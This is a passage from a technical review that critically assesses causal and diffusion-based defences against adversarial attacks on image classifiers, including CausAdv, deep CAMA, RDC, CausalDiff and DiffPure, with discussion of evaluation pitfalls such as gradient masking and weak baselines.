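These gains are in robustness to natural changes and accidental damage, and the main experiments include no adversarial attack. There is little reason to expect the gains to carry over to attacks, because a faint perturbation can't replace a background, and the PRBench results showed that models that resist random noise can still be vulnerable to attacks.

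### Switching off filters to detect an attack

Interventions inside the network may help to detect attacked pictures, which is the aim of *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024; revised January 2026), a different method from CausalAdv. Debbi removes the filters in the last convolutional layer one at a time. A filter is a small pattern detector, and the VGG16 network in his experiments has 512 of them in that layer. Each filter's score is P − P′, where P is the probability of the predicted class with the filter in place and P′ is the probability without it. Debbi calls a filter causal if its score is positive.

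This is a real intervention, but it identifies what causes the network's prediction, not what makes the label correct. If a perturbation activates a filter that makes the network answer "frog" for a picture of a dog, that filter also counts as causal. CausAdv therefore looks for unusual patterns in the scores. One test flags a picture that has few or no causal filters. Other tests compare the picture's scores with those of a prototype, the picture of the predicted class that the network labels most confidently.

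The test for missing causal filters detected every ImageNet picture attacked with BIM, a close relative of PGD, even at a budget of 4/255. It missed most pictures attacked with PGD at 8/255, but not at 16/255. Debbi attributes the BIM result to the attack leaving a picture with no causal features.

A simpler explanation is overconfidence. Suppose an attack puts the wrong class so far ahead that its probability rounds to 1. Removing any one filter may shrink the lead a little, but the probability still rounds to 1, so every filter scores zero. With a smaller lead, the same removal might lower the probability from 95% to 92%, and the filter would count as causal. If this is right, an attacker could evade the test by stopping the attack as soon as the label changes.

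The comparisons with prototypes raise many false alarms. In one, a picture passes if the prototype of its predicted class is among the five that correlate most strongly with the picture's scores. Only 4,211 of 6,000 clean ImageNet pictures passed, so the test flagged 30% of them. Among pictures attacked with untargeted PGD, 1,032 passed. A stricter comparison looks for the most important filters that a picture shares with its prototype. It let through very few attacked pictures, but even at its most lenient setting it flagged 72% of the clean ones.

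The results on CIFAR-10 look better, with 8,986 of 10,000 clean pictures passing the correlation test, but the PGD attack in that experiment rarely succeeded. At 24/255, three times the usual budget, untargeted PGD succeeded on only 1,049 of 10,000 pictures, while the single-step FGSM succeeded on 6,618. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, and at 8/255 it normally fools an undefended CIFAR-10 network on almost every picture. Debbi attributes the low success rate to CIFAR-10's greater resilience, but a fault in the attack's settings is more likely. Most of the PGD pictures in this test had not fooled the classifier, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well the test catches successful attacks.

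## Does modelling how an image was produced make the classifier harder to fool?

The defences so far all use a network that goes straight from the picture to the label. A generative classifier works in the other direction. It estimates how likely the picture would be under each label, written p(x | y), and picks the label that explains the picture best. Bayes' rule turns these estimates into probabilities:

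p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) · p(y′),

where the sum runs over all labels y′ and p(y) is how common a label is.

For example, suppose a classifier has to tell 7s from 1s by three parts of the drawing.

| Part | Share of 7s that have it | Share of 1s that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Bar at the top | 90% | 20% |
| Bar at the foot | 10% | 60% |
| Upright stem | 20% | 80% |

This example assumes that the parts occur independently within each digit and that the two digits are equally common. A picture with a top bar and neither of the other parts has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 if it is a 7 and 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.016 if it is a 1. The classifier therefore assigns a 97.6% probability to 7. If an attacker erases the top bar, the probabilities become 0.072 and 0.064, and the classifier still outputs 7, with 53% confidence. A direct classifier that relied only on the top bar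 would now output 1.

If the label, or the object behind it, causes the picture, p(x | y) describes the mechanism in the causal direction, which Kilbertus and colleagues thought more stable. A generative classifier may also be more robust for practical reasons. It has to model the whole picture, whereas a direct classifier can rely on whichever few patterns separate the labels. The generative classifier can also detect when a picture fits none of the labels well, because the picture's overall probability is low. In the example, erasing the bar cut that probability from 0.332 to 0.068.

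Modelling how an image was produced doesn't guarantee robustness. Suppose each of a picture's 3,072 values averages 0.51 under one label and 0.49 under the other, with independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation 0.25. A generative classifier with an exact model of this process only has to check whether the picture's average is above 0.5, and it is right 98.7% of the time. If an attacker lowers every value by 8/255, an average of 0.51 becomes 0.479, and the classifier is right on only about one in a million such pictures. Even an exact model doesn't protect the classifier when the attacker can change each value by more than the label does.

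### From digits to photographs

Early results on simple pictures were encouraging. In 2018, Lukas Schott and colleagues built a generative classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a separate model for each digit. They found that it resisted attacks better than ordinary networks. In 2019, Yingzhen Li and colleagues reported a similar advantage for generative classifiers. They compared these classifiers with Bayesian neural networks and concluded that the advantage came from modelling the picture, not from the random sampling that both methods use.

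Photographs were much harder for these classifiers, which used variational autoencoders to compress a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from that list. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) reports that such classifiers have an accuracy below 50% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

One likely reason is that the probability of a photograph depends on every pixel, including those that have little to do with the label. Suppose the logarithm of p(x | y) is −6,000 for "frog" and −6,010 for "lorry". The picture is then about 22,000 times as likely under "frog", but an error of 0.2% in either logarithm could reverse the answer.

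### Deep CAMA

Zhang, Zhang and Li, one of whom had led the 2019 study, gave the attacker a place in the causal graph. In their model, deep CAMA (short for causal manipulation augmented model), a picture X has three kinds of cause. Y is the label. M stands for manipulations that someone could impose from outside, such as shifting or rotating the picture. Z covers the remaining causes, such as a person's handwriting. The model treats the three as independent:

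p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) · p(z) · p(m) · p(x | y, z, m).

One network generates a picture from the label y and the variables z and m. A second network estimates m from the picture, and a third estimates z from the picture, y and m. For clean training pictures, the model sets m to zero, an intervention written do(m = 0). Training can also include shifted pictures, which need only be marked as manipulated because the model estimates m. After such training, the model could redraw a shifted digit in the centre by setting m to zero.

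To classify a picture, deep CAMA draws one plausible m and several plausible values of z for each label. It then gives label y the score

log Σₖ p(x | y, zₖ, m) · p(y) · p(zₖ) / q(zₖ | x, y, m).

Here q is the network's probability of proposing each zₖ. Dividing by q corrects for the network proposing some values more often than others.

Deep CAMA can also adapt to new manipulations. Under its causal assumption, a shift changes M but not how the label and the handwriting produce the digit, so the model can retrain only the parts connected to M. It does this using test pictures without labels, increasing the overall probability it assigns to them.

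Deep CAMA handled shifted images well. An ordinary network trained on vertically shifted digits did worse on horizontally shifted ones than a network trained only on centred digits. Deep CAMA didn't have this problem, and adapting it to just 1% of the shifted test images improved its accuracy.

Zhang, Zhang and Li also used FGSM and PGD to attack models trained on clean digits. Deep CAMA was much more robust than an ordinary network, and adaptation added 20 to 40 percentage points. Their test on photographs used only two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and frogs. Deep CAMA labelled 88.85% of the ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 95.60% for a larger conventional network. Deep CAMA was again the more robust of the two, and adaptation generally added 5 to 8 percentage points, although PGD with a budget of 0.2 (51/255) fooled even the adapted model.

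The gains from adaptation are weak evidence of resistance to a deliberate attacker. In these experiments, the model adapted to the whole attacked test set before classifying it. The attacks appear to have targeted the model as it was before adaptation, so changing the weights may have been enough to make them less effective. An adaptive attacker would take the update into account. The comparisons also leave out adversarially trained networks.

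The causal graph doesn't fit these attacks either, because it treats M as independent of the label, and PGD perturbations depend on the label. Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge that their design excludes such attacks and leave them to future work.

Their best evidence for the causal structure comes from synthetic data, for which they knew the true graph. The more variables they deliberately misplaced in the model, the less robust it became. Nobody can run the same check on photographs, because the true graph is unknown.

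Deep CAMA also doesn't scale to all ten classes of CIFAR-10. In *CausalDiff*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured Deep CAMA's accuracy at 32.19% on ordinary pictures and 3.38% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

### Classifying with a diffusion model

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, made generative classification of photographs practical. The network learns to predict the random noise in a picture to which noise has been added. Its errors tend to be smaller for typical pictures, so the average error over many noise levels estimates how improbable a picture is. Strictly, it gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the picture's probability.

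Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, built a classifier from such a model without making any causal claim. Their network also takes a label as input, and it predicts the noise once for each possible label. If e(y) is the weighted average error for label y, and all labels are equally common, then

p(y | x) = exp(−e(y)) / Σ exp(−e(y′)).

With errors of 20 for "frog" and 21.5 for "lorry", for example, "frog" gets a probability of 82%.

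This classifier never trained on adversarial images, but it scored 35.94% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, where an ordinary network scores zero. The classifier's gradients varied very little between random draws, so randomness probably doesn't explain the result. This is the clearest evidence that modelling images can make a classifier harder to fool, though the PGD-trained network from 2018 does better, at 44.04%.

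Using Bayes' rule is not enough by itself. In the same tests, an earlier generative classifier called SBGC labelled 95.04% of ordinary pictures correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones.

Chen and colleagues blame the remaining failures on imperfect diffusion models, because an optimal one reached 100% accuracy under AutoAttack. That result is weak evidence of how a better diffusion model would do on new pictures, because the model was optimal for a collection that included the test pictures and their correct labels. The resulting classifier picks the label whose pictures in that collection lie closest to the input. An attacked test picture is very close to its own original, so the correct label is almost guaranteed.

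To improve the real classifier, Chen and colleagues added a repair step called likelihood maximisation. It takes five gradient steps that make the picture more typical of pictures in general, without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255. The combination, called the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), scored 75.67% on 512 test pictures. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison scored 70.90% on the same pictures, a difference of about 24 pictures.

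Most of RDC's robustness seems to come from the repair step. An ordinary network scored 71.68% when Chen and colleagues put this step in front of it, with no generative classifier.

### How CausalDiff works

CausalDiff combines a similar repair step with a causal graph. It divides the causes of a picture into S, the features that determine the label, and Z, everything else. For a horse, S might include the shape of its eyes, ears and nose, while Z includes the colour of its coat and the background. In this graph, S causes both the label and the picture, whereas in deep CAMA the label causes the picture.

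An encoder turns each training picture into two lists of numbers, s and z. The diffusion model uses both when it predicts noise: s shifts its internal signals and z rescales them. A classifier then predicts the label from s alone. The training aims to maximise

I(X; S, Z) + I(Y; S) − I(S; Z) − λ · I(X; S, Z).

I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if they are independent. The first term makes S and Z describe the picture, and the second makes S predict the label. The third discourages S and Z from sharing information, and the last keeps them from storing every detail. In practice, training minimises a sum of four losses:

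α · (noise prediction error) + γ · L(label predicted from s, y) + η · (estimate of I(S; Z)) + λ · KL(encoder output ‖ bell curve).

The weights are α = 1, γ = λ = 0.01 and η = 0.00001.

This objective can't separate causes from correlations, because any pattern in S that predicts the label can help the classifier, whether or not it is causal. The third term may even work against the causal aim. If S contained the cow and Z contained the grass, S and Z would be correlated, and the network could avoid the penalty by moving the grass into S.

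The term seems to help against attacks. When CausalDiff was run without its repair step, removing the term lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 69.14% to 65.04%, a difference of 21 pictures out of 512. Separating S and Z also helped on artificial data, where accuracy under a strong PGD attack was 71.8% with the two separate and 61.4% with a single set of factors. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues generated those data from their own graph, in which S and Z are independent, so the data were certain to fit the assumption.

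CausalDiff classifies a picture in three steps:

1. It takes five gradient steps to make the picture more typical, as RDC does, but uses only faint noise to judge how typical it is.
2. It starts from the encoder's guesses for s and z and takes ten gradient steps to find values that better explain the repaired picture.
3. It predicts the label from s.

The search in the second step resembles the one that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed, with a learned model in place of their graphics program.

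### CausalDiff's results

The table gives the percentage accuracy that Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported on 512 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The StAdv attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 per value | AutoAttack, total size 0.5 | StAdv | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with synthetic pictures | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 | 47.85 |
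| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 | 82.38 |
| CausalDiff's repair step with an ordinary network | 83.20 | 74.61 | 75.59 | 82.23 | 77.48 |
| CausalDiff without the repair step | 91.21 | 69.14 | 84.96 | 91.21 | 81.77 |
| CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 | 86.39 |

CausalDiff's headline accuracy of 86.39% is an average over three attacks. The more relevant figure is 83.01%, its accuracy against the most effective attack, because an attacker could choose that one. StAdv, another of the three, raises the average considerably because it fooled the full version of CausalDiff on only about 2 of the 512 pictures. It did not change the accuracy of the version without repair. CausalDiff may really resist StAdv, but the attack may also have lacked a useful gradient.

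On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff was 56.25% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 53.12% for RDC and 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. The test used 512 images, so the three-point lead over RDC is within sampling error. On ordinary images, CausalDiff was much less accurate than RDC, at 65.62% compared with 80.47%.

The third test used GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give CausalDiff's result as 81.79% in their introduction but 82.62% in their abstract and results table. The higher figure is an average over two versions of AutoAttack and artificial fog, which isn't an attack. CausalDiff scored 80.86% under each version of AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network scored 74.78% with the 8/255 limit and 80.47% with the limit on total size, where CausalDiff led by about two pictures.

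Some of the baselines look far too weak. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report 24.36% for CausalAdv-M and 8.76% for CausalAdv-T on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but CausalAdv's developers reported over 50% for both under the same attack. Differences in the networks may explain some of the gap, but the comparison clearly can't be used to rank CausalDiff against CausalAdv.

It is also unclear why the search for s and z works so well. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the encoder's guess for s directly, without the repair or the search, the classifier scored 0.00% under AutoAttack. Adding the search raised this to 69.14%. But the search starts from the encoder's guess and takes only ten steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Unless the gradients are large, s will hardly move, so images that fool the encoder should usually fool the whole classifier too.

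A researcher could easily test for gradient masking by attacking the encoder alone and giving the resulting images to the full version of CausalDiff. If these images fooled the model much more often than AutoAttack's did, the reported robustness would come largely from masking. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report no such test.

### Why these defences are hard to test

RDC and CausalDiff both run gradient steps while classifying an image. To attack them exactly, an attacker has to calculate how a small change to the image would affect those gradients, which requires second derivatives and a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues could do this only for a version of RDC with one repair step instead of five.

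For the full version, they used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the repair step normally but ignores it when computing the gradient. With one repair step, accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under BPDA. Chen and colleagues conclude that BPDA is strong enough. They may be right, but BPDA could become less accurate with more repair steps, and the 75.67% result depends on the approximation.

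These defences are also slow. CausalDiff takes 4.97 seconds to classify one picture on an A6000 graphics processor, compared with 0.011 seconds for an ordinary large network. At that speed, the 5,000 attempts that Square Attack may make on a picture would take almost seven hours if the computer processed them one by one. Such long running times encourage researchers to use few test pictures, few attack steps and few random draws, which makes the results less reliable.

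The first results for DiffPure, a defence that Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, were misleading. DiffPure adds random noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it, a process called purification, then passes the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier. Nie and colleagues reported 71.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They computed the gradients with the adjoint method, an approximation that avoids storing every step.

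Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether this was the best way to compute the gradients. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used PGD with full gradients, more attack steps and an average over many random draws. Chen and colleagues also computed exact gradients, with 200 PGD steps and ten draws, and DiffPure's score fell in each of these evaluations.

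| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, original test | 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim | 51.13 |
| Li, Sun and colleagues | 45.83 |
| Chen and colleagues | 44.53 |

Another attack, *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023), reduced the accuracy of purification defences on CIFAR-10 by over 20% compared with earlier attacks. It avoids vanishing and exploding gradients by also disrupting the diffusion model's intermediate steps.

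Chen and colleagues noticed that part of the perturbation remained after the diffusion model cleaned the image, and that this fooled the ordinary classifier that followed. The attacks didn't make the diffusion model turn a picture into one of another class. These findings give some reason to prefer a generative classifier at the end of the pipeline.

Randomness may account for much of the remaining robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, from 2025, cites an evaluation in which accuracy fell to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled the randomness. This test is harsher than a real attack if the attacker can't predict the random draws, but it shows that little of the robustness comes from cleaning alone.

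In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% with DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth changes across the picture. This result doesn't belong in the table because DiffBreak limits how different the picture looks rather than how much each pixel value changes.

In the comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, DiffPure scored 81.40% under BPDA and CausalDiff scored 88.48%. But DiffPure scores about 45% when attackers use full gradients, so CausalDiff's BPDA result is weak evidence of robustness.

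### Has anyone re-tested CausalDiff?

No independent group appears to have re-tested CausalDiff. Its developers say their white-box attacks passed gradients through the whole process, including the repair and the search. That is the right approach, but they don't explain how they handled the memory needed or whether they kept the second derivatives. They mention averaging over random draws only for BPDA.

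These details can matter a great deal. Wesego and Rooshenas's defence, TARO, also repairs pictures by optimisation, combining a diffusion model's predictions at several noise levels. Its basic version scored 88.27% under a PGD attack that approximated the gradient through the repair process, but 71.09% under a version of AutoAttack that followed the full process, although the latter test used only 128 pictures. Another version, which also used a learned model of adversarial perturbations, scored 86.91% and 87.50% respectively. The fuller attack therefore doesn't defeat every such defence, but these are also the developers' own figures.

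Wesego and Rooshenas warn that ignoring higher-order gradients can severely inflate the apparent robustness of these defences. Their main comparisons don't include CausalDiff.

If CausalDiff's 83.01% held up, it would be more than nine points above the best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, though the ranking's rules on randomness and optimisation exclude CausalDiff. If its score fell as much as DiffPure's did, it would be about 56%, still respectable for a classifier that never trained on attacked images. Until someone outside the team attacks the full process, 83.01% is best treated as a loose upper limit.

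Recent work has also used diffusion models in ways that are easier to test. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes small classifiers trained on the internal features of a fixed diffusion model. These classifiers took little computation to train and gained some robustness, but they were less robust than the best adversarially trained networks.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training. It improves that training by using diffusion models to generate extra training images and to provide internal features for the classifier to match. Each use improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so classification takes no longer, and an attacker has only an ordinary network to differentiate.

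## Does the causal part explain the reported robustness?

Developers usually attribute the robustness of causal defences to how the network separates causal signals from the rest. This explanation could be wrong even if the robustness scores hold up, because causal methods also make other changes, such as training on attacked images, adding random noise or including a repair step. In *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) measured the separation and tested whether it correlates with robustness.

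Ness and colleagues compared four models: deep CAMA, a generative classifier; CausalAdv and DICE, which add causal terms to adversarial training; and CaaM, developed for pictures with unusual backgrounds. The last three used the same ResNet-18 network, but CAMA kept its original design, a variational autoencoder, so the comparison is not entirely like for like. They trained each model on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ran seven white-box attacks: four versions of PGD, two of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and FGSM. Each attack limited its changes to an image to either 8/255 per value or a total size of 1.0.

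### Measuring the separation

Each model computes a causal signal C, which is meant to describe the object, and a confounder signal S, which is meant to describe everything else. To see how far the two depend on each other, Ness and colleagues used distance correlation. For every pair of pictures, this measure takes the distance between their C signals and the distance between their S signals, then checks whether the two distances rise and fall together. It is 0 if C and S are independent and at most 1. It also picks up relationships that ordinary correlation misses, such as the one between the values −1, 0 and 1 and their squares, where it is 0.56. The separation score is

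separation = 1 − distance correlation(C, S).

The table gives each model's average separation score and its percentage accuracy before and after attack. The figures after attack are averages over the seven attacks.

| Model | Altered pictures used in training | Separation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | Shifted | 0.917 | 95.6 → 81.8 | 35.1 → 23.3 | 15.2 → 9.2 |
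| CausalAdv | Attacked with PGD | 0.819 | 99.3 → 97.4 | 80.5 → 45.4 | 52.4 → 23.7 |
| DICE | Attacked with PGD | 0.424 | 99.1 → 97.0 | 79.3 → 39.7 | 52.1 → 22.3 |
| CaaM | None reported | 0.132 | 99.6 → 18.3 | 83.6 → 4.5 | 54.7 → 1.7 |

Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, models with higher separation lost fewer points under attack (correlation 0.820, p = 0.001). Ness and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal separation helps robustness, though they say four models and three simple datasets are too few for a definite conclusion.

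### What the correlation rests on

The 0.820 correlation concerns the number of points lost under attack, not accuracy under attack. A classifier that labels every image "frog" scores 10% on CIFAR-10 before and after any attack, so it loses no points. This measure favours CAMA, which lost only 11.8 points on CIFAR-10 but started at only 35.1%. Ness and colleagues found a correlation of 0.429 between separation and accuracy under attack, which was not statistically significant.

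Most of the remaining pattern comes from CaaM, which has by far the lowest separation and the largest losses. Without its three results, the correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.48, and a correlation that large would occur by chance about one time in five with the nine remaining points. The p-value of 0.001 also assumes that the twelve results are independent, but they come from four models measured three times each. The four models fall in the same order on average separation and average loss, but two rankings of four items match or exactly reverse each other by chance one time in twelve.

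The models also differ in their training. CausalAdv and DICE learned from attacked images, but CaaM, as far as Ness and colleagues report, did not. That alone could explain why CaaM collapsed. Comparing only CausalAdv and DICE removes this difference, and the link between separation and robustness becomes much weaker. On CIFAR-100, their separation scores are 0.896 and 0.196, but their accuracies under attack are close, at 23.7% and 22.3%. On CIFAR-10, the more separated model did better by 5.7 points. On MNIST, DICE had slightly more separation and did slightly worse.

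The score may not mean the same thing for each model, either. CAMA computes its causal signal from the label and draws its confounder signal at random, so its design nearly guarantees low dependence between them. CausalAdv's confounder signal contains almost no information about the picture. A network trained to rebuild pictures from it did barely better than one given a constant input. A signal with so little information is nearly independent of everything, so CausalAdv could score high without having separated causes from correlations.

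Ness and colleagues also tracked DICE during training on CIFAR-100. After a certain point, separation rose while accuracy under PGD fell, the opposite of the pattern across models. They suggest overfitting as the cause, which is plausible, but this means separation can increase for reasons that don't improve robustness.

The study doesn't include a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training and without a causal term, so its results don't show how much the causal part of CausalAdv or DICE contributed. This evidence doesn't show that separation is useless. The safest inference is that training on attacked pictures matters a great deal.

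### A causal method with a proper control

In *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested the causal step of their method, CaaM, against a control, as Mao and colleagues did. CaaM starts from an attention map, which gives every internal feature value a weight *a* between 0 and 1. Multiplying the features by *a* gives the causal signal, and multiplying them by 1 − *a* gives the confounder signal.

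Training alternates between two steps. One step sorts the training pictures into four groups so that a classifier using the confounder signal behaves as differently as possible across groups. Birds on the ground might go in one group and birds in the sky in another. The other step trains the causal signal so that a single classifier works well in every group. Wang and colleagues call this "adversarial training", but it involves no attacked pictures.

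CaaM was tested on animal photographs from NICO, a collection that records the setting of each picture. Three of the ten settings for each animal appeared only in the test. A ResNet-18 with ordinary attention scored 42.46%, and CaaM scored 46.62%. With random groups instead of learned ones, CaaM scored 43.38%. About three of the four points gained therefore depend on how the method chooses its groups, which is decent evidence that the supposedly causal step helps.

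Yet attacks reduced CaaM's accuracy to 4.5% on CIFAR-10. This may not count against the causal account, since CaaM's score of only 0.064 suggests it never separated its signals there. But the design makes a low score likely, because the two signals are identical if *a* is 0.5 everywhere. Either way, CaaM gave almost no protection against faint perturbations, although it helps with unfamiliar backgrounds.

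### How to isolate the causal part

A convincing experiment would need a placebo, meaning a term with the same form and strength as the causal term but no causal content. Researchers could train one network design in five ways: normally, with the causal term alone, with adversarial training alone, with adversarial training and the causal term, and with adversarial training and the placebo. For CaaM the placebo is random grouping, and for DICE it could be confounder pictures made by masking random pixels.

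Every version should get the same amount of tuning, be trained from several random starting points, and be tested against both AutoAttack and an attack designed for that version. On 10,000 test pictures, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about half a point, and training runs vary too, so one run per version isn't enough to establish a gain of one or two points. If the real term beat the sham, its causal content would explain some of the gain, but if they tied, the gain would come from regularisation.

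Researchers could also vary the strength of the separation penalty within one method. This would show whether robustness changes with separation when everything else stays the same, which a comparison of four very different models can't show.

### The same pictures from different causes

Even a real gain over the sham wouldn't prove that the signal called "causal" is causal. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a limit on what any method can learn from unlabelled pictures. If several independent hidden factors produce the pictures, infinitely many other sets of factors would produce exactly the same pictures while mixing all the original ones together.

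A two-factor case shows why. Suppose an object's size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently, each following a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that converts u₁ and u₂ back to size and brightness and then draws the pictures produces the same collection as one that starts from z₁ and z₂. We therefore can't tell from the pictures which description is right, even though changing u₁ alone alters both size and brightness. The proof covers any independent factors with a probability density, including those that don't follow a bell curve.

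The theorem shows that no method without built-in assumptions can work on every possible dataset. But as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, real data may have structure that helps some methods find the right answer. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven artificial datasets with known factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. They found no reliable way to tell good models from bad ones without access to the true factors.

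Ness and colleagues say that causal networks face the same limit. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover them, because they train with labels. A network can learn from labels which patterns predict them, but not which of those patterns are causal. In the earlier example, cows and grass go together because farms have both. The same photographs and labels could come from a world where cows walk to wherever grass grows. If turf were laid everywhere, cows would appear in 73% of photographs in that world and 45% in the original one. A training loss computed from the photographs and labels is identical in both, so a low loss can't show which world the network is in. Telling the two apart requires an outside assumption, a record of where each picture was taken, or an intervention.

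### Do robust networks use what people use?

Some argue that if humans resist attacks because they use the right features, a network that resists attacks must have found those features too. The experiment by Reznik and colleagues on robust ImageNet classifiers is a good test of this.

They designed each picture to make two of these classifiers disagree, and the set covered every pair of labels from eight classes. For example, one classifier might confidently label a picture a lion while the other labelled it a race car. Ten people judged each picture and rated their confidence.

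Each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time on the adversarial pictures designed to target it. Ambiguous pictures don't explain this, because each person's choice matched the majority of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

The split between the two classifiers could also have been uneven. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four classifiers, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. So none of the four comes close to matching people's category boundaries.

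Each classifier's agreement with people falls to chance only on pictures designed to expose that classifier. On pictures designed to expose the other three, the four classifiers' agreement with people ranged from 64.6% to 72.0%. For seventeen other robust networks the range was 60.7% to 73.2%, and the more robust ones did not agree with people more often. Pairs of these networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't all share one set of boundaries that differs from the human one.

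This is strong evidence against inferring human-like features from robustness. But the experiment compares labels, not the reasons for them, so it doesn't show that the networks rely on non-causal features. The generated pictures also differ from real photographs by far more than the small changes under which adversarial training keeps a label stable. Generative classifiers may match human judgements more closely. In 2020, Tal Golan and colleagues found that generative classifiers predicted human judgements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than the direct classifiers they tested.

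Some attacks that fool robust networks also change what people see, though. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. One altered horse no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it. From this small study, the researchers estimate that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, even at 8/255.

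The causal argument assumes that a faint perturbation doesn't change the causal features. This is probably close to true for attacks on an undefended network, but to fool a very robust one, the attacker sometimes has to change what the picture shows. A classifier that used exactly the features people use would then be marked wrong too.

### Causal gains and gains from scale

On CIFAR-10, adding a causal term to adversarial training has typically raised the AutoAttack score by one to five points. Adding training data raises it considerably more. In the ADML experiments, a WideResNet-28-10 trained without ADML scored 51.2% after ordinary adversarial training and 64.0% with synthetic images added to the training data. Other training details may account for some of that 12.8-point gain, but probably not most of it. Adding ADML raised the score by another 6.5 points.

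The spread among defences without causal terms is even wider. The ten RobustBench models examined in *Auto-ART* (2026) range from 43.21%, for a fast version of adversarial training from 2020, to 70.69%, for a 2023 network trained on synthetic images. Bunzel puts the average of 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at 53.44%. CausalAdv and HICAT, when trained without extra data, are within about two points of that average.

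Bartoldson and colleagues studied scale systematically. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither reduces E. Better synthetic pictures lower E and change B. The networks saw nearly every picture only once, so more data also meant longer training. Training longer without new pictures has a different effect, because ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone tends to overfit.

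Dividing the computing budget according to the formula raised the best AutoAttack score from about 71% to 74%. Changing the network layout had previously added only 0.4 points to the 70.69% model's score. A causal term that reliably added two points at this level would therefore be valuable, but most of the reported gains start from scores near 50%, where improvements are easier to achieve.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as scale increases, which is about where Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance on attacked pictures. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as their best network needed. They conclude that progress depends on better training methods and network designs. Causal ideas could contribute to these if they can beat a placebo.

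### What outsiders have found

CausalAdv has had the most outside scrutiny, with conflicting results. Ness and colleagues adapted its published code and got 80.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, almost exactly what its developers reported. Their 45.4% under attack is lower than the developers' 54.44% under PGD, but their average includes attacks with a total size of 1.0, twice the usual limit. The CausalDiff team's much lower scores for CausalAdv therefore more likely reflect a training problem than a broken defence. The two-point gain remains unconfirmed because Ness and colleagues trained no baseline for comparison.

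Outside results for CAMA are less favourable. Ness and colleagues and the CausalDiff team measured similar ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, but accuracy under attack was 23.3% and 3.38% respectively. The 23.3% is an average over seven attacks, including the single-step FGSM, whereas the CausalDiff team used AutoAttack. CAMA also draws random values while it classifies, which can make gradient attacks less effective. Much of its apparent stability, which is part of the evidence for the 0.820 correlation, may therefore be due to weak attacks.

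Hua and colleagues partly confirmed CiiV's robustness. The scores quoted for ADML, CAFE, HICAT and CausalDiff are their developers' own measurements.

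## Why might uncertainty reveal an attacked image?

The other remedy is to detect when the classifier may have been fooled, so that it can withhold a label or pass the picture to a person. This requires a measure of the classifier's uncertainty about a picture, and the probability that an ordinary network assigns to its label is a poor measure of that.

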